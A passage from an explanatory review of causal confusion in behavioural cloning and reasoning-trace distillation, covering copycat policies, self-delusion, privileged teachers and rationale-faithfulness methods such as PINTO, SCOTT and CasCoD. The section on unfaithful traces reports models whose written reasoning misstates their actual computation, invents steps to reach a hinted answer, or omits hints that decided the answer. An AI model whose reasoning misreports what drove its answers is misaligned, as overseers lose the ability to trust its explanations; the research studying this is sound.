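|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Expert's | T²ε | 1,000 |
| Interactive expert | Learner's | uTε | u |
| Behavioural cloning when the expert covers the learner's states | Expert's | min(TCuε, T²ε) | Cu, up to 1,000 |

For example, if C is 20 and u is 1, the last bound is 20. Once Cu reaches 1,000, coverage no longer improves the guarantee.

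The traffic-light example from the discussion of copycat policies shows how coverage limits the damage. Let the state be the colour of the light and the previous action. In the 100-frame recording, there is only one frame in which the light is green and the expert's previous action was braking. The copying policy is in that state for the last 40 frames, so C is 40. Its error rate on the recording is 0.01. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, the bound is 100 × 40 × 1 × 0.01 = 40, exactly the number of frames in which the car wrongly brakes. The T²ε bound would be 100.

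The same calculation suggests correcting this by using a simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then giving the recorded frames from those states more weight in training. In this example, the single frame at the switch from brake to throttle would count 40 times, so ignoring it would raise the training loss substantially. Spencer and colleagues call their family of such methods ALICE. They prove that with accurate weights the extra error grows in proportion to T rather than T², without querying the expert again. But plain cloning already did well on the benchmarks they tried, which left little room to show that ALICE improves on it.

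### The prize and the frog

All of this assumes that the learner can see whatever the expert responds to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example where it can't. Drivers on a highway respond to the tail lights of the car in front, but footage from a drone overhead doesn't show those lights. The learner is missing a cause of the drivers' actions, whereas the brake light in the earlier example was a misleading extra input.

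Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the consequences with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Recordings of the game include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

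A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert chooses each box with probability 1/2, and that a prize always follows. Both facts are correct. To imitate the expert, the model picks a box at random. Let a be the box it opens and θ the box that holds the prize. If the model then predicts the contents as it learned to do from the recordings, it calculates

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

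The term P(θ | a) is 1 for the opened box because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model's own choice reveals nothing, since the model didn't know. Treating that choice as an intervention leaves the probability of each arrangement at 1/2:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

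The model uses its own action as evidence about the world, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. Both actions are familiar, since each box is opened in half of the recordings, and the model has fitted the recordings perfectly. Neither more recordings of this kind nor a larger model would change the answer.

### How the delusion affects later actions

If the model makes only one choice, the delusion distorts a prediction but not that choice. The delusion affects behaviour once the model has to act again. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down when they hear a forecast of ice. A self-driving car without the forecast might conclude that there can't be any ice because it is driving fast.

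Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling task in which the effect can be calculated. One of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best, but it can see which pulls pay out.

If the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, arm 3 should become less likely to be the best. In the expert's data, however, a pull of arm 3 is six times as likely when arm 3 is the best arm as when another arm is. A loss on arm 3 is a third as likely when arm 3 is the best. An imitator that combines the two doubles the odds of arm 3 against each other arm, so its probability of being the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the imitator treats its pull as an intervention, it drops the factor of six, and the probability falls to about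 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 always the best. When the model treated its past actions as evidence, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 pulls in one run, pulled mostly arm 2 in another, and settled on arm 1 in the third. When it treated them as interventions, it was pulling mostly arm 1 by the end of every run. Six short runs can only illustrate the point, but their results match the calculation's prediction.

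Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a version of this task more thoroughly, with 2,000 steps and 100 trials per setting. They calculated both policies directly from the true probabilities, so a lack of data or capacity could not have caused the failures. The policy that treated its past actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The policy that treated them as the expert's actions matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change to the task could determine which. When it failed, it could keep pulling the first arm it had chosen at random, which was the best arm only one time in five.

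Choudhury and Bagnell, who co-wrote this paper, had also helped write the objection to de Haan and colleagues, so the paper helps connect the two sides of the dispute. It groups de Haan and colleagues' 2019 work with studies of covariate shift and makes its own causal argument only about missing information.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the delusion during training by using different teaching signals for observations and actions. For observations, they use what they call factual teaching, in which the loss depends on the probability the model had assigned to what happened.

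For each action, the model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden information, then reveals what it would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action is added to the history it uses for the next prediction. This is counterfactual teaching because the expert's action is not carried out.

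Suppose the boxes stay in place for a second round. In the recordings, an expert who opens box 1 in the first round always opens it again in the second. Under the new training, the model opens box 1 at random and finds a frog half the time. When it finds a frog, the expert recommends box 2. The model learns to switch boxes after finding a frog, and it also learns that a box it chose itself contains the prize only half the time.

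Recordings alone cannot supply this signal. When the model opens the box with the frog, the recording of that game doesn't show what comes next, because the expert never opened that box. In any recording where the expert did open it, the box held the prize. Counterfactual teaching therefore needs an expert who can respond to what the learner does. DAgger needs one too, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it was meant to reduce errors in unfamiliar states. If a model could predict the expert's actions perfectly and nothing was hidden, DAgger would offer little advantage. When information is hidden, the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has.

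### When the delusion does not arise

If the model can see which box holds the prize, its own choice adds no information about the arrangement. P(prize | θ, a) and P(prize | θ, do(a)) are then equal, so ordinary cloning works. The same is nearly true when observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues expect this to limit the problem in many practical domains.

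Between these extremes, Vuorio and colleagues expect a small error when the learner can infer most of the hidden information from how the environment responds, and a large one when most of it comes from the expert's choices. Cloning is therefore poorly suited to a perfectly consistent expert in an unpredictable environment. Swamy and colleagues found that cloning succeeded in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each action then revealed less about the hidden information.

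It also matters whether the expert can see the hidden factor. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these cases. A weather forecast is information that only the expert has. A bump in the road that jolts both the car and the driver's hands is noise, which affects the recorded actions without giving the driver a reason for them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that a learner can infer some of the expert's extra information from the history of the task.

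But history also contains the learner's own actions. Swamy and colleagues tested this trade-off with a simulated running animal that had to reach a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner the last five time steps made behavioural cloning worse on average but did not cause a similar decline with DAgger.

### What more data can fix

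The accounts predict different outcomes as the number of demonstrations and the size of the model increase. If the learner sees everything the expert uses and the demonstrations cover every relevant combination of inputs, the failure should shrink and eventually disappear. If the expert relied on information the learner can't see, a cloned policy can fit the demonstrations as well as possible and still act wrongly.

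Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, constructed an example that contains only the second problem. There are two routes to a goal. The exposed route works only in calm weather, and the sheltered one works three times in four whatever the weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The learner can't see which way the expert is facing. It has a compass, but the wind reverses the reading.

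Since the air is usually calm, following the compass is the best way to predict the expert. A policy that follows the compass succeeds 68.8% of the time in the original weather, not far below the expert's 75%. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, that policy's success rate falls to 39.6%, while a policy that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route still succeeds 75% of the time.

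The demonstrations contain every combination of inputs, and errors can't accumulate because there is only one decision. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some observations more weight can't help. Following the compass is the best prediction of what the expert does for each observation, so it remains the best under any weighting.

They also show that errors can still accumulate after the confounding is removed. They gave a cloning method only the inputs that a causal analysis had approved and tested it on simulated robots in mazes. It reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, but 71.2% in a large maze, where they took about 700. With a humanoid robot and runs of more than 1,000 steps, it reached only 30.8%. The humanoid is also harder to control, so the length of the task may not explain the whole decline. In the large maze,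 though, the robot visibly followed the expert's path at first and then drifted away from it.

Hidden information can make imitation impossible if it also changes between the demonstrations and later use. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) consider a hidden factor that affects which actions are rewarded but not what happens next. They prove that the same demonstrations can then be consistent with two different experts, and that copying the wrong one may earn the lowest possible reward. If the reward doesn't depend on the hidden factor, the learner can still imitate the expert, provided the demonstrations include every value of the factor that the learner will meet.

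Vuorio and colleagues prove a theoretical exception to the rule that data can't make up for hidden information. A learner can recover the right policy from infinitely many demonstrations if each is infinitely long, the hidden factor stays fixed throughout it, and the expert keeps returning to every combination of state and action. The learner can then work out how the environment behaves in each demonstration and use only that behavior to judge which demonstration its own situation resembles. Ordinary cloning would not benefit, because it would still use its own past actions as evidence of the hidden factor.

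If more demonstrations improve the learner's performance, that is good evidence that limited data was at least part of the problem. A failure that persists is harder to interpret. The expert may have had information the learner couldn't see, the demonstrations may lack the combinations of inputs that would separate a cause from its correlate, or the model may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Giving the learner the suspected missing information would help distinguish these explanations, as would asking the expert what to do when the cause and the correlate point to different actions.

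## What would count as causal confusion in a copied reasoning trace

Researchers can make a teacher model continue any text they choose, so they can find out what it would have written if an earlier step had been different. They can't do this with a recording of a human driver. But to use such tests to detect causal confusion, they first need to define what in a reasoning trace corresponds to the pedestrian and what corresponds to the brake light.

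### The causes of a written step

The causal graph for distillation has four main parts: the question, the teacher's internal computation, the written trace and the answer. The question influences the computation, which produces the trace. The trace influences the answer because the teacher takes the trace as input when it writes the answer. The computation may also influence the answer directly, since a teacher can compute an answer before writing any of the trace. The student's training data contain the question, the trace and the answer, but not the computation.

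The same pattern repeats at every token. If the text so far ends in "17 × 4 =", the teacher's processing includes something that amounts to a multiplication, and the student should learn that operation. The numbers 17 and 4 correspond to the pedestrian. The layout of the trace, its length so far and the number of times "Wait" has appeared could correspond to the brake lights, which predict the next token without influencing it.

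Features of a reasoning trace could also be real causes of what the teacher writes next, because anything a model writes becomes part of its input. This differs from a brake light, which never causes the driver to brake. Whether a feature is a nuisance correlate therefore depends on the teacher, and we can test this by changing the feature and seeing whether the teacher continues differently.

### Three failures

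A student may bypass its trace, working out the answer directly from the question and writing the steps without using them. Training can't rule this out, as the earlier example of the student that recalled 408 shows. Bypassing is harmless when the student can answer correctly without the steps. It becomes causal confusion when the teacher needed the steps but the student relies on something in the question that tends to accompany the answer, such as the wording of a familiar problem. The student then fails when the numbers change but the wording stays the same.

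A student model may copy a trace's style, length or format without performing the operations that produced it. This is the closest counterpart to a driving model that brakes because the brake light is on.

A student may also treat its own earlier tokens as if a competent teacher had written them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, and does so again after a customer corrects it to tacos. The chatbot treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu, much as their model predicts a prize in whichever box it opened. The earlier student that wrote 58 for 17 × 4 and kept adding made the same mistake. Almost every product in the teacher's traces was right, so during training a written product was good evidence of the true one.

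The student fails to check the 58, which the teacher would have checked. To show this, a researcher has to put the same error into the teacher's text and see whether the teacher corrects it.

### An illustration: "Wait" in a multiplication trace

Suppose a teacher's traces contain 1,000 products, 50 of which the teacher first gets wrong. Each time, the teacher compares the product with its factors, detects the error, and then writes "Wait" followed by the right number, so the word is an effect of checking.

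Before training, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.001 after any product. Its loss, counting only whether the next word is "Wait", averages 0.346 per product. A student that learns only that "Wait" follows one product in 20 lowers the loss to 0.199. A student that checks each product, and gives the correct choice a probability of 0.99, lowers it to 0.010. Learning the frequency of the word therefore gives about 44% of the reduction that checking gives.

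Suppose the student that learned the frequency now does its own multiplication and gets 100 of 1,000 products wrong. It writes "Wait" about 50 times, on average after five wrong products and 45 right ones. In the teacher's traces, a different number always followed "Wait", so the student may well replace the 45 correct products with incorrect ones. A count of the word would still show the student using it as often as its teacher.

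Training still favours checking, just as it favours reading the traffic light over repeating the last action. But a student that cannot multiply reliably may learn only the frequency, however many traces it sees.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) finds at least two uses of "wait" in real traces, separated by the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, and after it the word tends to introduce a re-check of something already settled. There is also some evidence that a distilled student can learn more than how often to write "wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examines an eight-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 and finds internal features, active just before the word, that raise or lower its probability. Intervening on these features led to different behaviour, including starting again,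 recalling earlier knowledge and double-checking. In that student, "wait" is connected to what happens next, though this doesn't establish how often the student's checks catch a real error.

### Whether the teacher has a hidden input

The student never sees the teacher's computation, but that computation is not a hidden confounder if the teacher receives only the question and its own text, because those two inputs determine the probability of every possible next token. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue against the idea that a model has a sudden insight when it writes "aha". They argue that the model's next pass after the word differs from the previous one only because its input is one token longer. A model does store intermediate results from earlier tokens, but it computed them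 from the same text. Chance affects which token the model picks, but the chosen token then becomes part of the text.

P(next token | text) therefore equals P(next token | do(text)), so the problem is unconfounded in Spencer and colleagues' sense. This supports their view that the failure comes from covariate shift, in which case varied enough traces and a capable enough student would fix it.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Few traces contain errors like the 58, and a small student may be unable to do what a large teacher does in one step. Both factors are in the text, but such a student can't compute their product in one step, so the number already written is its best evidence of the true product. A student can therefore learn to rely on its own text even when its teacher had no extra information.

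### Where hidden information enters

People often prepare training data in ways that give the writer of a trace information the student will lack. The clearest case is a teacher that has seen the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a distilled seven-billion-parameter model 100 problems it could solve only some of the time. When given only the problem, the model averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 uses of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". When its prompt also included a full worked solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses of such words.

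Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, either all unguided or all guided (written with the solution in the prompt). Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on unguided responses and to 20.2% after training on guided ones. A filter on final answers would have kept both sets. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the guided responses teaching the model a confidence that was justified only when the solution was in the prompt. But the guided responses were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't determine how much of the drop came from their lack of expressed doubt and how much from their length.

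Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, calculate how much of such a teacher's behaviour a student cannot learn. Let z be the question and the text so far, R the reference solution that only the teacher sees, and A the next token. If q is the teacher's distribution over next tokens and p the student's, the smallest average gap between them is

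$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid z, R)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big)\right] = I(A; R \mid Z = z)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and the right-hand side measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the solution the teacher has seen. Suppose half of the reference solutions to a problem begin by substituting a variable and half by factorising, and the teacher always follows its reference. The best the student can do is give each opening a probability of 1/2. Its remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and more training won't reduce it.

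Seeing the solution helps most when an attempt is going wrong. Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts partway and had the same model finish them. Of the attempts that had originally failed, the model finished 77% correctly when it could see the solution and 37% when it couldn't. Of those that had originally succeeded, it finished 99% correctly with the solution and 95% without it. A teacher that can see the solution therefore relies on it most when a student most needs an example it can follow.

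A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) reports that a student improved under a larger teacher whether or not the teacher saw reference solutions, but scored lower and reasoned more briefly when the teacher saw them. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes the signal from a teacher that sees the answer as a mixture of real understanding of the problem and a shortcut specific to the reference answer. One method it covers estimates the shortcut by giving a teacher the answer without the problem, then removes that part of the signal.

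Even a teacher that has seen no solution can produce misleading data if someone discards its wrong answers. When the teacher can't decide between two cases and guesses, the filter keeps only the correct guesses. Every guess in the training data is then right, so a student may learn to guess when it should test both cases.

Removing or summarising private reasoning also hides causes, because a student trained on the visible part gets conclusions without much of the work that led to them. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the actual intermediate tokens of their leading models. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the solution left after they deleted the thinking was only 640 tokens long.

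Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) note in *Didactic to Constructive* that experts also leave gaps in their solutions, since they write for human readers who can fill them in. One solution in their data uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A student trained on many such solutions may learn to assert whatever the next step requires. The missing proof can be worked out from the question, so the gap hides information only from a student that can't do this.

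Fine-tuning on expert solutions can severely damage a model's reasoning, and Mendes and colleagues partly blame the steps that those solutions skip. But expert solutions also contain no backtracking and differ in many other ways from the model's own writing, so the damage alone doesn't identify the cause. If a model fills in the skipped steps while looking at the solution, it may force the derivation towards a result already in view. DAIL, the training method that Mendes and colleagues propose, tries to counter both the skipped steps and the forced derivations.

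### When the trace misreports the teacher's computation

A student could copy a trace perfectly and still not learn what the teacher did, because the trace may misreport the teacher's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Some of its features behaved like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

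A student trained on that description would learn to carry digits, which is harmless because carrying works for any two numbers. The student might even learn a more general method than its teacher's. In another, more worrying example from Barez and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. A student that copies this learns to write steps that don't follow. The two examples are equally unfaithful, but only the second is an invalid derivation, so faithfulness and validity need separate tests.

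In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces leave out something that determined their answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or metadata containing an answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39%. The R1 result is relevant to distillation because many student models were trained on R1's traces.

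In the more recent *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the difference. Classifying the same responses a second way gave R1 a rate of 94.8%. R1 sometimes omitted a decisive influence in all these measurements, but they don't give a reliable rate.

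The hints in Young's test always pointed to a wrong answer, but people who build training sets usually keep only traces with correct answers. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, filtering for correct answers would tend to keep the traces least likely to acknowledge hints.

Taking away the thinking makes the concealment worse, because a student trained only on the final answers would rarely see what had influenced them. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise found that models mentioned the hint only in their thinking in 55.4% of cases.

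### What evidence would establish each failure

Causal confusion in the strict sense requires three findings: changing the suspected feature doesn't change the teacher's next step, the same change does alter what the student does, and this dependence on the feature makes the student perform worse in use. The test on the teacher is needed because a student that ignores its reasoning trace may have copied a teacher that ignores its own.

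| Suspected problem | Test | Result that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The student bypasses its trace | Change a step that the answer needs, then let teacher and student continue | The teacher follows or corrects the changed step; the student gives its old answer regardless, and fails on new questions where it can't guess |
| The student copies the surface | Train one student on the same style with broken operations, another on the same operations in a plain style | The style carries over to the student but the ability to perform the operations does not |
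| The student trusts its own text | Put the same error into both models' working | The teacher corrects the error; the student builds on it, though it recognises the error in someone else's work |
| The teacher had hidden information | Train on traces written with and without that information, or give it to the student | Removing the difference in information closes a gap that more traces left open |

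The condition about someone else's work distinguishes misplaced trust from a lack of skill. If a student can't recognize that "17 × 4 = 58" is wrong, it needs to learn multiplication before it can learn when to check.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a test that can be used for both bypassing and misplaced trust. They take a correct solution, alter one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue. The model may reach the right answer without mentioning the alteration, notice it and recover, or follow it to a wrong answer. Google's Gemma-2-9B, a general model rather than a student trained on long traces, followed the alteration in 3.9% of cases on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A model that ignores its working on easy arithmetic may therefore depend on it elsewhere, so a test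 for bypassing should use problems that are hard for the model being tested.

Jia and Mu also show how easily the classification can go wrong. A rule that looked for words such as "wait" counted some of the inserted text as self-correction and missed recoveries that used no such word. When a language model was the judge, the share of non-propagating continuations labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. Counting wrong final answers was much more stable. However, the errors they inserted are artificial, and a model might respond differently to its own mistakes.

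*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning. To pass, the model has to change its reasoning or its answer in response, and it must give an explicit reason for any departure from the inserted argument. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the model abandoned an argument without explaining why. A model that silently corrects a false argument also fails, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models bypass their traces. Han and colleagues found no reliable relation between passing and accuracy after allowing for differences between models and tasks, so a high benchmark score can't replace a test of this kind.

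Surface copying is the hardest of the failures to establish by editing a finished student's text, because it concerns what the student learned from its training data. Comparing students trained on different traces is a more direct test, but better accuracy after training on traces with broken operations would not be conclusive. The student may already have been able to perform the operations, and the traces may have taught it only to write at length before answering. Researchers therefore also need to measure what the student could do before it saw any traces.

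## Whether the student's answer depends on the reasoning it writes

A student can often guess an answer from the question alone. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks why someone brought a swimsuit to a ski resort. A student can pick the correct option, "To swim in a heated pool", by matching "swimsuit" with "swim", without using the rationale it wrote beforehand.

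Ordinary training does little to discourage the student from answering from the question alone. For a question q, a rationale r and an answer a, the last part of the loss is −log P(a | q, r). Suppose a student that uses only the question gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.105. Using the rationale as well might raise the probability to 0.99 and lower the loss to 0.010. This reduction is less than 0.1, and the total loss also includes every token of the rationale. There may be no reduction at all when the rationale doesn't justify the answer, as in many of the GPT-3 rationales that Wang and colleagues examined for *SCOTT*.

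The training data also can't show the student whether to answer from the question or from the rationale. Developers usually keep only rationales that lead to the correct answer, so the two nearly always point to the same option. A brake light that always comes on in the same frame as the braking creates the same ambiguity.

### Agreement and dependence

A common measure of faithfulness in this literature is LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability). A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the student's answer a′, once with the rationale and once without it:

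$$\text{LAS} = \text{Acc}(q, r \to a') - \text{Acc}(q \to a')$$

If the simulator is right 80% of the time with the rationale and 60% without it, LAS is 20 points. A high score means that the rationale and the answer agree, but they can agree even if the answer doesn't depend on the rationale. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested a small student that answered first and wrote its rationale afterwards. The rationale could not have influenced the answer, but the student's LAS on OpenBookQA's science questions was still 12.3, close to the 13.8 of a student that wrote its rationale first.

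Intervening on the rationale is more informative. A researcher can hide it, scramble it, cut it short or replace it with an argument for another answer, then see whether the student's answer changes. In *SCOTT*, Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the rationales of students with three billion parameters. One student, trained on human-written rationales, lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. It was slightly more accurate than the other students, so its accuracy did not reveal that it was ignoring its rationales. Larger students tended to have higher accuracy and lower LAS, presumably because they were better at answering without a rationale.

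### Lowering confidence when the rationale is missing

In PINTO, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) writes a separate rationale for each answer option. T5-base (220 million parameters) reads the question, the options and one rationale at a time, and scores each option. Only T5-base is trained on the task.

During training, T5-base sees the intact rationales and a damaged copy. The damage consists of either masking the rationales completely or replacing 30% of their tokens with random ones. With intact rationales, the target Q gives the correct option a probability of 1. With damaged rationales, the target is

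$$Q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon\,U$$

where U gives every option the same probability and ε is between 0 and 1. With five options and ε = 0.5, the correct option has a target of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A model that remains certain without a usable rationale therefore incurs a higher loss. But the correct option still has the highest target, so this training makes the shortcut less rewarding while continuing to teach it.

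| Dataset | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, ordinary training | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.68 | 59.48 | 61.67 | 18.75 | 24.22 |
| StrategyQA | 58.12 | 57.11 | 60.87 | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.85 | 56.65 | 58.85 | 17.03 | 18.02 |
| QASC | 35.58 | 37.50 | 37.82 | 37.91 | 38.98 |

Accuracy and LAS rose on all four datasets, though only slightly on QASC. Wang and colleagues then gave the model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same answer options. Accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA after PINTO training, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 after ordinary training. PINTO training made the model several times more sensitive to its rationales, but the model still did nearly as well with irrelevant ones. The test may understate the dependence somewhat,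 because the substituted rationales were still about the same answer options.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

SCOTT adds the combination that ordinary data lack, in which the question suggests one answer and the rationale another. The teacher, again GPT-NeoX, first writes a rationale for the correct answer. It favours tokens that become more probable when it knows that answer, which discourages generic remarks. It then receives a wrong answer a′ as if it were correct and writes a rationale r′ for it. The student trains on the ordinary examples and also learns to give a′ after reading r′:

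$$L_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the tokens t_i of the wrong answer, so the student doesn't learn to write r′ itself. For example, one question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the correct answer is no. If r′ is that gentle exercise outdoors relieves back pain, the student has to answer yes, so a student that answers from the question alone gets this example wrong.

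Because a label tells the student whether each example is factual or counterfactual, the student could learn to follow the rationale only when it sees the counterfactual label. However, counterfactual training also made students more sensitive to damage in the rationales they wrote themselves, so they had probably learned to follow rationales more generally.

Wang and colleagues tested SCOTT on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, QASC and the fact-checking dataset CREAK. It improved LAS, which measures faithfulness, but accuracy stayed about the same as with other kinds of distillation. Human judges found that 63% of the rationales the teacher wrote for StrategyQA under SCOTT supported the answer, compared with 48% of those it wrote in the ordinary way.

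### Separating the rationale from the answer

Dai and colleagues later compared SCOTT with several other methods using a larger student, LLaMA2-7B. ChatGPT generated the rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, and the researchers also evaluated the students on four unfamiliar reasoning and science tests.

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | Average accuracy, all five tests | LAS on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
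| Answers only | 51.5 | 48.2 | n/a |
| Ordinary distillation | 54.2 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| *Distilling Step-by-Step!* | 42.4 | 43.2 | 3.3 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| CasCoD | 59.4 | 49.6 | 36.2 |

A student trained by ordinary distillation did slightly better on the familiar tasks than one trained on answers alone, but much worse on the unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that a student settles on an answer as soon as it reads the question, and that this answer then restricts the rationale it writes. SCOTT did worse than ordinary distillation on both accuracy and LAS in these experiments, so its earlier results may not carry over to other students and tasks.

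CasCoD, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, first trains the student to produce the rationale from the question, and then to produce the answer from the question and the rationale together:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rationale}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

The best results came with α around 0.3 or lower. It is doubtful, though, that this removes the shortcut. Ordinary distillation already minimises the sum of the same two terms, because

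$$-\log P(r, a \mid q) = -\log P(r \mid q) - \log P(a \mid q, r)$$

With α = 0.5, CasCoD's loss as written is half the ordinary loss, apart from the fixed phrase between rationale and answer. The student is still given the question when it learns to answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but a version that computed both terms in a single pass did worse. Something about the two-pass training helped accuracy, although LAS rose by less than one point.

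To test their explanation, they compared each student's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. On one set of unfamiliar tasks, when the immediate answer was wrong, the reasoned answer was also wrong 79.7% of the time after ordinary distillation and 73.3% after CasCoD. But question difficulty is a confounder, because a hard question tends to make both answers wrong even if neither influences the other. A more accurate student will also make fewer errors of both kinds.

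### Training on correct and faulty rationales

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe CoPeD, which trains the student on two tasks. In one, the student writes a correct rationale, the statement "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it receives one of the teacher's faulty rationales, labelled as wrong, and has to write the correct rationale.

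CoPeD also weights examples differently. If L_r is the loss on an example's rationale and L_a the loss on its answer, the weight falls as L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a| rises. This expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so the weight depends on whichever part the student predicts less well. Xie and colleagues instead present the last term as a measure of how well rationale and answer match.

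With LLaMA2-7B, CoPeD averaged 52.9% on the same five tests, compared with 49.9% for CasCoD and 44.3% for ordinary distillation in a new set of runs. With Mistral-7B, CoPeD averaged 61.2% and CasCoD 61.6%. Two language models judged that LLaMA2-7B's rationale supported its answer in 81.2% of cases with CoPeD, 77.4% with CasCoD and 74.2% with ordinary distillation.

Those judges assessed only whether the rationales and answers agreed, since nobody altered the student's rationales to see whether its answers changed. CoPeD also never trains the student to answer after a faulty rationale, so the question and the rationale still agree whenever the student learns to answer. Xie and colleagues report that the students struggled to tell whether their own rationales were correct. CoPeD may have improved the rationales without making the answers depend on them more.

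### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Many newer reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared such models with distilled ones. They divided each response into the model's thinking, the written steps that follow it and the answer, then changed one part at a time while holding the others fixed. They replaced the thinking or the steps with random reasoning, or hinted at a wrong answer in the question.

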